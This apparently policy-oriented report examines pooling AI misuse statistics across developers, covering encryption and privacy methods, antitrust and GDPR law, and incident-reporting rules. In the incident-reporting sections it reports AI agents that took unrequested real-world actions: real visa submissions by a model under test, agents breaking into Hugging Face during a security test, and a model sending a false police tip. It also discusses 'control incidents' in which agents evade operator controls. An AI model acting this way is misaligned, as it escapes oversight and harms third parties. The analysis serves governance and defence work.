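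Neither minimum prevents one company from dominating a figure. In 2023, the eight healthcare companies supplied half of the study's records. If one of them was much larger than the others, the healthcare figures would mostly describe that company.

Secrecy also makes the results harder to check. The number of records fell by 24% between 2023 and 2025, while the number of organisations fell only from 103 to 101. One or more large employers may have left, which could explain part of the change in the pay gap. The council warned in 2023 that only high-level comparisons between years were possible, because different organisations take part each time.

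Mistakes are difficult to correct for the same reason. In 2018, Lapets and colleagues used a modified version of the system to add up nine companies' spending with minority-owned businesses. One company tried to enter a number above the system's limit of about 4.3 billion. The researchers raised the limit midway without seeing anyone's figures, but they learned that this company's number was above the old limit. They warn that recovering from a wrong entry is often impossible.

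### Cyber losses at seven companies

De Castro, Lo and colleagues (2020) introduced MIT's SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement), which is closer to a misuse pool because it combines data on security incidents. Companies rarely share details of attacks because they fear harming their reputation or revealing their defenses to competitors.

The seven companies in the first test averaged 50,000 employees and $24 billion in annual revenue, according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*. Each encrypted information about its defences, its losses from attacks over two years and the failures that led to them. A central server added up the data without decrypting it by using homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. Every company then had to use its own secret key to unlock the result. A single company could therefore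 prevent anyone from reading the data, but could also block the result for everyone.

In the 50 incidents, the costliest failures were in preventing malware, blocking communication over unauthorised ports (network entry points that should be closed) and managing security logs. Each led to total losses of more than $1 million. All seven companies had reported that they blocked unauthorised ports, so a survey of their defences would have missed this weakness, which the pooled data revealed. Pooled misuse data could similarly show AI developers which safeguards offenders get past even though every company has them.

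*Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* notes that the prototype could only count and add, and that people had to enter the data by hand on computers cut off from any network. One company formatted its data wrongly, which affected the analysis. The MIT team hoped to recruit 70 or 80 companies, partly to get better estimates. A larger sample would also make a total less likely to reveal the size of a single loss.

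*Advancing SCRAM*, a 2024 MIT thesis by Magrefty, confirmed that concern by showing that the platform's published totals could reveal sensitive information about individual companies, even though the encryption had worked. Magrefty used linear programming, which can find the highest and lowest possible values of a hidden number from a set of known totals. In the three-developer pool, C can already tell that A has between 0 and 121 flagged accounts, and each further total the pool publishes may narrow that range.

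Magrefty found existing privacy methods inadequate for such small datasets and proposed two others. One groups similar values and reports summary statistics for each group, which preserves the rough size of the losses. The other turns numbers into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company lost more than $1 million. It then applies randomised response, in which chance determines some of the answers.

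In a textbook version of randomised response, each company privately flips a coin before answering a yes-or-no question. After heads, it answers truthfully. After tails, it flips again and answers yes or no according to the second flip. No single answer proves what the company's true answer is, but the analyst can correct for the coin flips to estimate the true number of yeses. With seven companies, this estimate has a standard error of about 2.3, so the analyst could easily estimate four yeses when the true number is two. Six AI developers would have much the same difficulty, and might do better to publish fewer totals, each covering all six companies and a longer period.

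## Competition, data-protection and incident-reporting law

Even if developers leave their logs in place and encrypt their totals, three legal questions remain: whether competition law lets rivals exchange the figures at all, whether data-protection law covers the figures or their computation, and whether the developers must also report the underlying events to a government.

### When rivals may exchange information

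Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Price-fixing is illegal whatever the reason. Courts usually judge information exchanges under the more lenient "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. The EU's equivalent, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, covers informal coordination as well as agreements. Rivals can break it just by telling one another what they plan to charge.

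Companies that want to keep prices high need to know what their rivals charge and to notice quickly when one of them undercuts the rest. Recent figures for each company help with both. Figures from last year help much less, and an industry average may show that a company has cut prices but not which one. If an independent body collects the figures and returns only averages, the companies' staff never see a rival's figures.

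Using an independent collector gives no protection under competition law if the collector passes too much information to competitors. In 2023 the US Justice Department sued Agri Stats, a firm that gathered data from competing meat processors and sold detailed reports back to them. The department alleged that the firm encouraged processors to use the reports to raise prices and reduce supply.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) once had a fairly exact rule for such exchanges. In policy statements on health care, last revised in 1996, they described a "safety zone" for surveys of prices and wages. They would not normally challenge a survey that met these conditions:

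1. A third party, such as a government agency, a university or a trade association, managed it.
2. The participants' data were more than three months old.
3. At least five participants contributed to each published statistic, none of them accounted for more than 25% of it, and nobody could work out a participant's own figure from the result.

The statements applied to hospitals and doctors, but lawyers in other industries used them as a guide. The three developers in the running example would have failed both parts of the last condition, because there are only three of them and A supplied 100 of the 171 flagged accounts, or 58%. Six developers would have been enough to meet the minimum, but any member with more than one and a half times the average count would have exceeded the 25% limit. The three-month delay would do little harm to a study of yearly trends, but it would make the pool useless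 for warning members about a new scam.

The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, calling them overly permissive on information sharing, and the FTC followed in July. Doha Mekki, a senior official at the department, argued that algorithms could now extract information about a competitor from old or aggregated data. Researchers who reconstruct records from published tables similarly argue that aggregated data can reveal information about individuals.

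The withdrawal did not make such exchanges illegal, and courts still consider how old and how detailed the data are. But companies can no longer check a plan against a list and expect the agencies not to challenge it. In late 2024 the agencies also withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

Rivals would find it hard to fix prices using counts of banned accounts. Accompanying figures, such as the total number of users or a breakdown by country and industry, are riskier. A pool would reduce its competition-law risk if it published only combined rates, after a delay, through a body that no member controls.

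### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July 2026 that would give AI companies more certainty. Under the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), organisations would not break antitrust law by exchanging information about certain AI security risks in good faith and exclusively for security purposes. The risks include:

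- theft or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security;
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee an AI system or shut it down.

A separate clause would allow companies to agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI, again only to reduce these risks. They would first have to notify the Justice Department in writing of the risk and the proposed restriction. They would not have to give this notice to exchange information.

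To claim the bill's protection, a company sued by a rival or customer would have to prove that it acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the bill covers. Anyone receiving information would need internal controls to limit its use for other purposes. The bill would not permit exchanges of price or cost information. The Justice Department could ask a court to stop an arrangement, even one made in good faith, if it was likely to increase the risks overall.

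Statistics on malware development or on questions about pathogens would probably qualify under the bill. Statistics on ordinary scams probably would not, and those on an influence operation might qualify only if one of the four named states was behind it. A pool that relied on the bill would therefore have to separate its figures by type of misuse. User numbers are neither prices nor costs, but a company would have to show that they were needed for security. The bill would leave EU competition law unchanged.

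Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides sponsor the bill in the House, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). The Senate sent its version to the Judiciary Committee, the last step recorded in PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026). Banks and Schiff also submitted an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to the Congressional Record on govinfo. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. This step in the negotiations did not change the law.

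Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes the fullest case for the bill. Its writers developed an earlier proposal at the Law Reform Institute, which also advised the sponsors. They argue that researchers need to warn their counterparts at other companies quickly, but company lawyers cannot approve these contacts without a slow review of the facts. Their main example is distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

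They also point to cybersecurity as a precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Companies remained unsure, partly because a statement by federal agencies does not bind private plaintiffs, and Congress passed an explicit exemption the following year. That law does not cover most AI risks. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, a stopgap measure keeps its protections in force only until 11 December 2026.

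Much of the evidence that antitrust law deters AI companies from sharing information comes from the companies themselves, which may have other reasons to withhold it from rivals. Just Security acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may also play a part. The distillation example is a weak argument for protecting pooled statistics, because companies would need to share data such as account indicators, network origins and coded versions of prompts. These data identify particular accounts, so a DataSHIELD-style pool would never release them.

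### Sharing threat statistics and agreeing to slow down

The antitrust dispute in late 2026 was mostly about cooperation to slow AI development, rather than information sharing. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the exchange amounted to an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions, and they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

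Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to start work. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The alleged agreement would limit what the companies sell. A pool that reports how many accounts developers have banned for malware sets no such limit, and each member can respond to the figures as it likes. The legal risk would rise sharply if the members met to discuss a worrying figure and agreed not to release new models until that figure fell. Members could reduce that risk by sending security staff rather than executives to the pool's meetings and by keeping release plans off the agenda.

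In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published answers from unnamed antitrust experts on whether companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can change a law.

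Both sides expect safety arguments to do badly in court. One of the experts cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a justification for engineers' ban on competitive bidding, and Just Security wants Congress to act because it expects such arguments to fail. This suggests that members of a statistical pool would have a poor defence if they argued that safety outweighs the harm. They would do better to show that the figures are too old and too aggregated to harm competition.

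Existing procedures also suit a pool better than they suit researchers with an urgent warning. A company can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned arrangement, but the answer often takes months. That is too slow for a warning about a new jailbreak, but acceptable for a pool that will run the same few tables every quarter. Members could also register the pool under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act if its work met the Act's definition of a joint venture. Registration limits antitrust plaintiffs to their actual losses instead of three times that amount. Just Security describes this route as unsuitable for informal contacts between researchers, but a pool would have a written contract to register.

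### When a total is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that the data holder or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, time and available technology. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information.

A total of 171 flagged accounts is not personal data because it reveals nothing about a particular person, but other aggregates can be personal data. In 2014, European data-protection authorities recommended three tests for anonymity: whether someone can single out a person, link two records about the same person, or infer something about a person. The small laboratory's table fails the third test because all four of its accounts were flagged.

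Statistics that look harmless separately can also reveal individual values when combined. Huth and colleagues recovered 250 exact values from means and covariances that DataSHIELD had allowed, so those statistics contained personal data if anyone could connect the values to people. The legal status of a result therefore depends on what else the developer has released and who can combine it, as well as on whether the result passes a threshold of three or ten. Differential privacy can support a claim of anonymity, but the GDPR doesn't specify how low epsilon must be.

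The GDPR can also apply to how members use a statistic. Its preamble describes statistical results as aggregate data that are not used to make decisions about a particular person. Suppose the pool finds that tool access more than triples the odds of a flag. The odds ratio is not personal data, but if developer B adds it to a detector and uses the detector to ban someone, B is processing that person's data and needs to justify doing so.

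### What *EDPS v SRB* changed

Companies often replace names with codes before sharing data. In September 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on this practice in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the board could match the codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the board should have told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte would receive their comments.

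The court made three points that matter here:

- A person's opinion is information about that person, without any further test of what it contains or how someone uses it.
- Coded data are not always personal data for everyone. If the recipient has no reasonable way to identify the people, the data may be anonymous in the recipient's hands.
- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on what the sender can do. The board could identify the commenters, so it had to name Deloitte as a recipient even if Deloitte could identify nobody.

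On the second point, the court rejected the supervisor's view that coded data remain personal for everyone as long as the key exists. The case concerned the separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data the same way the GDPR does.

Under the ruling, the same pooled file can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another. The coded snapshot on A's DataSHIELD server is still personal data for A because A has the original logs. If A sent the coded rows to a university, they might be anonymous there, but they might not be if A sent them to B, which could compare them with its own logs and recognise a customer who uses both services. In either case, A would have to tell its users about the recipient.

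Federated analysis avoids much of this if only anonymous aggregates leave A's server, because A then has no outside recipient of personal data to name. This advantage disappears if A's updates are detailed enough to reveal a record, as a score vector computed from a single account would be.

### Why local computation needs a legal basis

"Processing" in the GDPR covers almost anything a company can do with personal data, including using it in a calculation or anonymizing it. When A's server fits a regression to A's accounts, A is processing its users' data even though no row leaves the server, so it needs one of the legal bases in Article 6.

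A's most likely legal basis is legitimate interests, since people who write malware are unlikely to consent. This basis involves three steps. A must have a genuine interest, and the preamble to the GDPR mentions fraud prevention and network security. The processing must be necessary, so A should not run a language model over full conversations if counts of existing flags would answer the question. A must then weigh its interest against those of its users, including people it has banned by mistake.

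A also collected the data to provide a service, not to study misuse across the industry. The GDPR treats producing statistics as compatible with the original purpose if the company uses safeguards such as pseudonymising the data and limiting what it includes. Using chat logs may need additional legal grounds, because people write about their health, religion and politics, and the law restricts the use of such information. It also restricts the use of data about criminal offences, which could include a label such as "fraud" on somebody's account. All these conditions would be easier to meet with a table of fixed categories than with the raw text.

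The analyst may also have legal duties. In 2018, the Court of Justice held that an organisation can be jointly responsible for processing data without access to it. Pool members who decide together which queries to run may therefore share responsibility for what happens on A's server. If so, they would need an agreement on who answers users' requests and complaints.

If an analyst rebuilt A's records, A would probably have suffered a data breach. A would then have to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of discovering the breach, unless it was unlikely to put anyone at risk.

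### What developers must report to governments

The EU AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious events involving those models. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, adds specific deadlines. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also requires AI developers to report serious events. The US federal government has issued a demand and some voluntary guidance.

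| Rules | Events covered | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police |
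| White House task force | Incidents involving a developer's models | Immediately | Federal officials, through a process still being designed in October |
| Federal guidance | Serious uninstructed actions by AI agents, and near misses | Voluntary | Three federal agencies |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Nearly all the misuse developers find is far below that level. A banned phishing account would not normally trigger a report under the EU rules either, unless someone could connect it to serious harm.

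The federal measures followed an incident at Anthropic. Instead of filling in a practice copy of a government form, a model the company was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the real State Department website. Anthropic reported this to the government in October. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then declared disclosure mandatory. But according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the statement gave no penalties or means of enforcement. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that the task force also has no statutory authority. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still said that companies decide how, when and what to report.

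Three federal agencies wrote the voluntary guidance: the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains its central idea, the "control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody asked for and that get around its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. Actions directed by an attacker, for instance through instructions hidden in a web page, cannot be the main cause of a control incident. The guidance therefore excludes most misuse, where a person wants the model to do harm. The task force's interest is broader and includes hacks and jailbreaks.

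New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, that would displace the incident-reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois.

### Incidents that the rules miss

In summer 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU, but *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the think tank GovAI, points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation or make developers share the lessons with one another. GovAI also notes that the public learned of recent incidents from researchers, companies and government testers,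 even though several governments already had reporting rules.

Companies can also fail to notice incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, other developers found similar cases that they had not previously discovered or disclosed. Hoefer describes another case, in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July and the company did not detect it until late September. A duty to report within 15 days of discovery does not address the two months before the company detected the incident.

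GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, rules requiring developers to keep certain data, and trials of legal protection for companies that report early. These changes would mostly help with models that misbehave on their own, and less with ordinary misuse, which consists of many small cases that no regulator would want to receive one by one.

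### Individual reports and pooled statistics

The details in an incident report let an investigator reconstruct what happened, find out which safeguard failed and warn others who use the same one. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for such information, including preventing a recurrence, discovering new risks, testing safeguards and estimating risks for insurers. The first two depend on the details of a case, which a count of incidents leaves out.

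Insurers also need to know how often something goes wrong, which is hard to estimate from a file of incident reports. The file contains only events that somebody noticed and that met a legal threshold, and it doesn't show how much people used the system without trouble. A pool could provide rates, including for minor misuse, but not the reasons a particular safeguard failed. If the pool showed a sudden rise in one kind of malware, the developers would still have to exchange case details through another channel to stop it.

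Governments can produce statistics from the reports they receive. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about critical safety incidents. The threshold for these incidents is high and there are few leading developers, so the report may have the same problem as the Boston wage council. A table with only one or two incidents could easily reveal which company was involved.

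The Frontier Model Forum worries that voluntary sharing could trigger a duty to report, and argues that companies will share less if joining an exchange exposes them to new obligations. A pool could do this because reporting deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident. Suppose a pooled query prompts C to re-examine some old bans, and C finds that one of the accounts was used to help disrupt a hospital. C may then have only days to report it, so a cautious lawyer might prefer that C not run such queries.

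This would seldom happen with counts of banned accounts, because few of those accounts involve harm on that scale. When it did, the public would have good reason to want the report. A sensible rule would treat sending a count to the pool as neither a report nor an admission, and would leave the duty to report the underlying event unchanged.

Records of the pool's work could also end up in court. Hoefer notes that a candid incident report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what a company knew and when. A pooled total reveals much less, but if the coordinator keeps each member's figures, a court could order it to hand them over. With secure aggregation, the coordinator would have only the masked numbers and the total. Each developer would still have its own logs, and DataSHIELD's permanent record of every command would show which questions the pool had asked and when.

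## What pooled misuse figures can and cannot measure

A pooled calculation can be private, lawful and exact and still mismeasure misuse, because it only combines the flags each developer has recorded. The number of flags depends on the detector as well as on the users.

### What a flag count mixes together

Suppose developers F and G each have 100,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to people who misuse the service. F's detector catches 80% of them and G's catches 40%, so F reports 80 and G reports 40. F appears to have twice as much misuse, although the two companies have the same amount. The pooled total is 120, but the true total is 200. Neither DataSHIELD nor secure aggregation can correct this, because neither company's records identify the 80 misusers the detectors missed.

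The share of misusers that a detector catches is its sensitivity. Detectors also raise false alarms about innocent accounts, so the expected count is

flags = sensitivity × misusers + false-alarm rate × innocent accounts.

Innocent accounts outnumber misusers by 999 to 1 here, so even a tiny false-alarm rate matters. If F wrongly flags 0.01% of its innocent accounts, that adds about 10 flags to its count. If G wrongly flags 0.1%, that adds about 100. F now reports 90 flags and G reports 140, so G seems to have more misuse, even though most of its flags are wrong.

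G's staff can remove many false alarms by reviewing the 140 flags, though some requests will stay ambiguous. Sensitivity is harder to measure because it depends on accounts that nobody has flagged. G has 60 missed misusers among 99,860 unflagged accounts, so a random check of 10,000 unflagged accounts would find only about six on average.

Some comparisons still work with a weak detector. If G's detector catches 40% of misusers both this year and last year, and confirmed flags double, then misuse has doubled. When G introduces a new detector, it can run the old one alongside it for a few months to see how much of any rise comes from the new detector.

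Associations are reliable only if the detectors work equally well on every group. In the earlier example, tool access multiplied the odds of a flag by 3.44. But developers may watch accounts with tool access more closely because those accounts can do more damage. If the detectors caught 80% of misusers with tool access and 40% of those without, and raised no false alarms, the true odds ratio would be about 1.72. The joint regression would still give 3.44, and its confidence interval would exclude the true value.

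DataSHIELD's users have had a similar problem. Cadman, Elhakeem and colleagues (2023), in *Associations of Maternal Educational Level, Proximity to Green Space During Pregnancy*, combined 18 studies of up to 206,180 children, partly to examine whether children weigh more for their height if their mothers had diabetes during pregnancy. The recorded rate of diabetes ranged from 0.8% to 8.1% across the studies. Most of the studies had not tested every woman, so some women with diabetes but no obvious risk factors may have counted as healthy.

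At ages 8 to 13, the children of mothers with diabetes had a body mass index 0.18 standard deviations higher than other children. The association was weaker in the two studies that had tested every woman's blood. Cadman and colleagues took this as a sign that selective testing might have distorted the main estimate, although two studies are few and may differ from the others in other ways. They recommend repeating such analyses separately for each method of measurement. AI developers could do the same for each type of detector, but they would have to reveal which type they use, and with six companies the groups would be tiny.

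### Definitions, tests and denominators

Developers could compare their figures if they agreed on what counts as misuse, tested their detectors on the same examples and divided their counts by the same kind of total.

Existing taxonomies help only partly with definitions. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* separates incidents, which cause harm, from hazards, which could cause harm, but lets each jurisdiction decide which ones to cover. A developer that bans an account for writing malware often can't tell which label applies because it doesn't know whether anyone used the malware. The OECD also has a common framework for reporting incidents, but *When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on the OECD's site, notes that the framework lacks fields that security teams need, such as a classification of vulnerabilities.

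Security catalogues fit misuse better, but companies use different ones. The study of Anthropic's 832 banned accounts used MITRE ATT&CK, while OpenAI's October 2025 report uses categories such as "LLM-Optimized Payload Crafting", which come from a framework made for language models. Someone would have to match the two sets of categories before adding the counts.

Health researchers call this work harmonisation, and it is slow. *The EU Child Cohort Network's core data* (Pinot de Moira, Haakma and colleagues, 2021) describes how 17 studies prepared 130 basic variables for analysis with DataSHIELD. A central team wrote a manual giving each variable a precise definition, unit and set of permitted values, and four studies tested it first. Each study then converted its own data, which took between three and eight months. The share of variables a study could produce ranged from 21% to 92%, excluding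 seven administrative variables.

Each study did its own conversion, so some could have misread the manual. The central team looked for such mistakes by comparing summary statistics across studies and investigating large differences. A similar check on F and G would reveal the gap between 80 and 40, but someone would still have to examine both detectors to explain it.

Harmonisation also loses detail. *The International Psychosis Epidemiology Consortium Virtual Databank* describes combining data on marital status from two studies. One study used categories such as divorced and widowed, while the other used categories such as living alone and living with parents. The combined data could only distinguish married from everything else. Similarly, a developer that distinguishes 50 kinds of fraud could contribute only a total if another member has a single label for fraud.

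The child cohort network publishes a catalogue showing how each study produced each variable, including the code. AI developers could not safely do the same, because offenders would learn what triggers a flag. They could show these details to an auditor instead.

A shared test set would measure the detectors themselves. Each developer would run its detector on the same labelled examples and record how many harmful ones it caught and how many harmless ones it flagged. With 400 harmful examples, a measured sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. The Frontier Model Forum's evaluation datasets for prompts with both harmless and harmful uses could be a starting point. But investigators often judge an account by its behaviour over time, so the test would need whole account histories as well as single prompts. An independent body would have to keep the examples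 secret and replace them regularly, or developers could train their detectors on them and offenders could learn what to avoid.

The results would reveal the gaps in each developer's safeguards, but developers could keep the results private by correcting their own counts before pooling. F would divide 80 by 0.8 and G would divide 40 by 0.4, so both would enter 100. However, nobody else could check the corrections.

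The denominator, the total that a count is divided by, can change a rate as much as the detector does. If only 40,000 of F's accounts were active this quarter, including all 100 misusers, the misuse rate is 0.10% of registered accounts but 0.25% of active ones. *Harmonization of maternal balanced energy-protein supplementation studies* reports a similar problem in medicine, where researchers had harmonised their key variables but were still discussing the denominators for death rates.

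It also isn't always clear what one account represents. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam that used a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer, whose own software connected directly to the model. The scammers may have been dealing with hundreds of targets at a time, but that customer would add only one to a count of accounts. Some flagged accounts belong to victims. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), attackers steal the keys that customers' software uses to reach the model, and the attackers' activity then appears under the customer's name. One political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

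### Rare cases

DataSHIELD's thresholds and the noise in differential privacy both hide small counts, so they can hide the rarest misuse, which may be the most serious. Withholding small counts can also distort the figures that remain. Suppose six developers with 100,000 accounts each find 2, 2, 2, 2, 8 and 8 cases of a rare misuse. The combined rate is 4 per 100,000. If each server blocks counts below three, only the last two developers contribute, and the rate appears to be 8 per 100,000. The developers can avoid this error by using secure aggregation and applying the threshold only to the combined total of 24.

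Analysts also cannot look for unusual records, because DataSHIELD prohibits methods that identify outliers or extreme values, as *Depression Mediates the Association Between Childhood Emotional Abuse and the Onset* notes. In misuse data, an outlier may be the most important case. A table would count the political hacker in Anthropic's report as one offender, even though this person took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign management platform.

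Developers can make small counts publishable by adding them up over a longer period. If the minimum is ten cases and the counts for four quarters are 2, 2, 2 and 9, they can publish a yearly total of 15. Readers would learn how common the misuse is, but not that most of it happened in the last quarter.

Broader categories allow faster publication but can hide a change. Suppose 4 of the 400 cases in a weapons category involve help with pathogens. If those 4 become 8, the total rises by only 4, while chance alone typically moves a count of 400 by about 20.

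Severe cases are better reported individually. An individual report does not require a minimum number of cases, but it may identify the company or even the offender. These reports cannot replace totals, and Anthropic warns that the cases it publishes are the most notable and novel ones rather than typical misuse. A pool could use individual reports for cases above an agreed level of severity and yearly totals for everything else.

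### One offender, several developers

Adding up developers' counts also overstates the number of offenders when the same offender appears in more than one developer's data. OpenAI later linked the influence operation "A2Z" to one exposed by Anthropic. If both companies had contributed to a pool covering 2024 and 2025, the actor behind these operations would have been counted twice.

If F has found 80 offenders and G has found 40, there could be from 80 to 120 different people. Duplicates also make a regression look more precise than it is, because the regression treats one person's behaviour as two independent observations.

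Pooled figures can miss offenders as well as count them twice. In the February 2026 report, OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The wider effort used AI models, especially Chinese ones, running on its own computers. OpenAI could count the attempt, but pooled data from American developers would contain no record of how those models were used.

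The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid monitoring. A fall in the pool's figures could therefore mean that the most capable offenders have moved elsewhere.

### Counting overlaps with private set intersection

F and G could find duplicates by comparing the email addresses of banned accounts, but they would have to show each other their lists. Replacing each address with a code offers little protection if both companies use the same public method, because either one could apply the method to addresses it suspects and look for matches in the other's list.

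Private set intersection solves this by letting two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the others. One common version works like this:

1. F and G turn each address into a number with the same public method. Each company then scrambles its own numbers with a secret key.
2. They exchange the scrambled lists.
3. G scrambles F's list again with its own key, shuffles it and sends it back. F does the same to G's list but keeps the result.
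4. F compares the two lists. The order of the keys makes no difference, so an address on both original lists produces the same doubly scrambled number.

Because G shuffled the list, F learns how many addresses match but not which ones. If 20 match, the companies have found 80 + 40 − 20 = 100 different offenders, assuming each offender uses one address.

With more than two developers, pairwise comparisons aren't enough, because an offender might use three services. *Accountable Private Set Cardinality for Distributed Measurement* (2022) describes a way to count the distinct entries across all the lists, which is the number the developers need.

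Developers might also want to know which of their banned users other developers have banned. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) describes a method that reveals an entry only if it appears on a minimum number of lists. Each participant turns every entry on its list into one piece of a secret. Pieces from the same entry can be combined to recover the secret only if there are enough of them. A coordinator tries combinations of pieces and tells the participants which of their entries matched.

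Arpaci and colleagues tested the method on real network logs from Canadian institutions. It took 170 seconds for 33 institutions with up to 144,045 internet addresses each, whereas the best earlier method would have needed days. The coordinator learns which institutions share each matching address, but not the address itself. In a misuse pool, the coordinator could see that A and C have many offenders in common. *Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (2025) makes the holders of each match traceable because investigators may need to know who reported it.

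Even a version that reveals only the number of matches can expose someone. If F submits a list with one name and gets an answer of 1, that person is on G's list. Withholding answers below a minimum would prevent this, but F could still submit two long lists that differ by one name and compare the answers, as in a differencing attack. *AnonPSI* (Jiang, Du and Yan, 2023) shows how an attacker can learn more by choosing the size of each group carefully. In its example, three of eight people are on the other party's list, and two queries reveal the status of 0.93 people on average. Limiting queries and adding noise make such attacks harder, but one of the paper's attacks is designed to cope with noise.

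Matching on several identifiers, such as email addresses, phone numbers and devices, finds more duplicates but can also reveal more. *PrivacyGo* (2025) criticises an existing system that lets participants learn the number of matches for every combination of identifiers, which means seven counts for three identifiers and 1,023 for ten. *The Privacy-preserving Padding Problem* (2021) proposes adding dummy entries to both lists, some of which match, to inflate the count by a random amount.

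The cryptography also cannot stop a participant from making up its list. *Authenticated Private Set Intersection* (2025) warns that a dishonest participant could submit every possible entry if there are few enough to list. There are only 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers, so a rival with enough computing power might recover G's entire list this way. The paper proposes authenticating the entries, but no outside authority certifies who has misused a chatbot. Developers could instead limit comparisons to one per quarter, set a maximum list length, and let an auditor check the lists against their records.

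Finally, matching works only if offenders reuse their details across companies. Someone who registers with a new email address at each company will appear to be several people, and innocent customers of the same VPN, a service that hides users' internet addresses, may appear to be one person. OpenAI made the A2Z connection through Anthropic's published report, so a comparison of email addresses might have missed it.

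### Statistics or case material

Pooled statistics are useful for questions about many cases. Stopping a particular attack usually requires material from the case itself.

| Task | Are pooled statistics enough? | What else the developers need |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how common a misuse is | Yes | Known detector sensitivity and an agreed denominator |
| Follow a trend | Yes | Stable detectors, or an overlap between old and new ones |
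| Find risk factors | Yes | Equal detection in the groups compared |
| Compare safeguards | Yes | The same attempts against each safeguard |
| Block a jailbreak | No | Its text |
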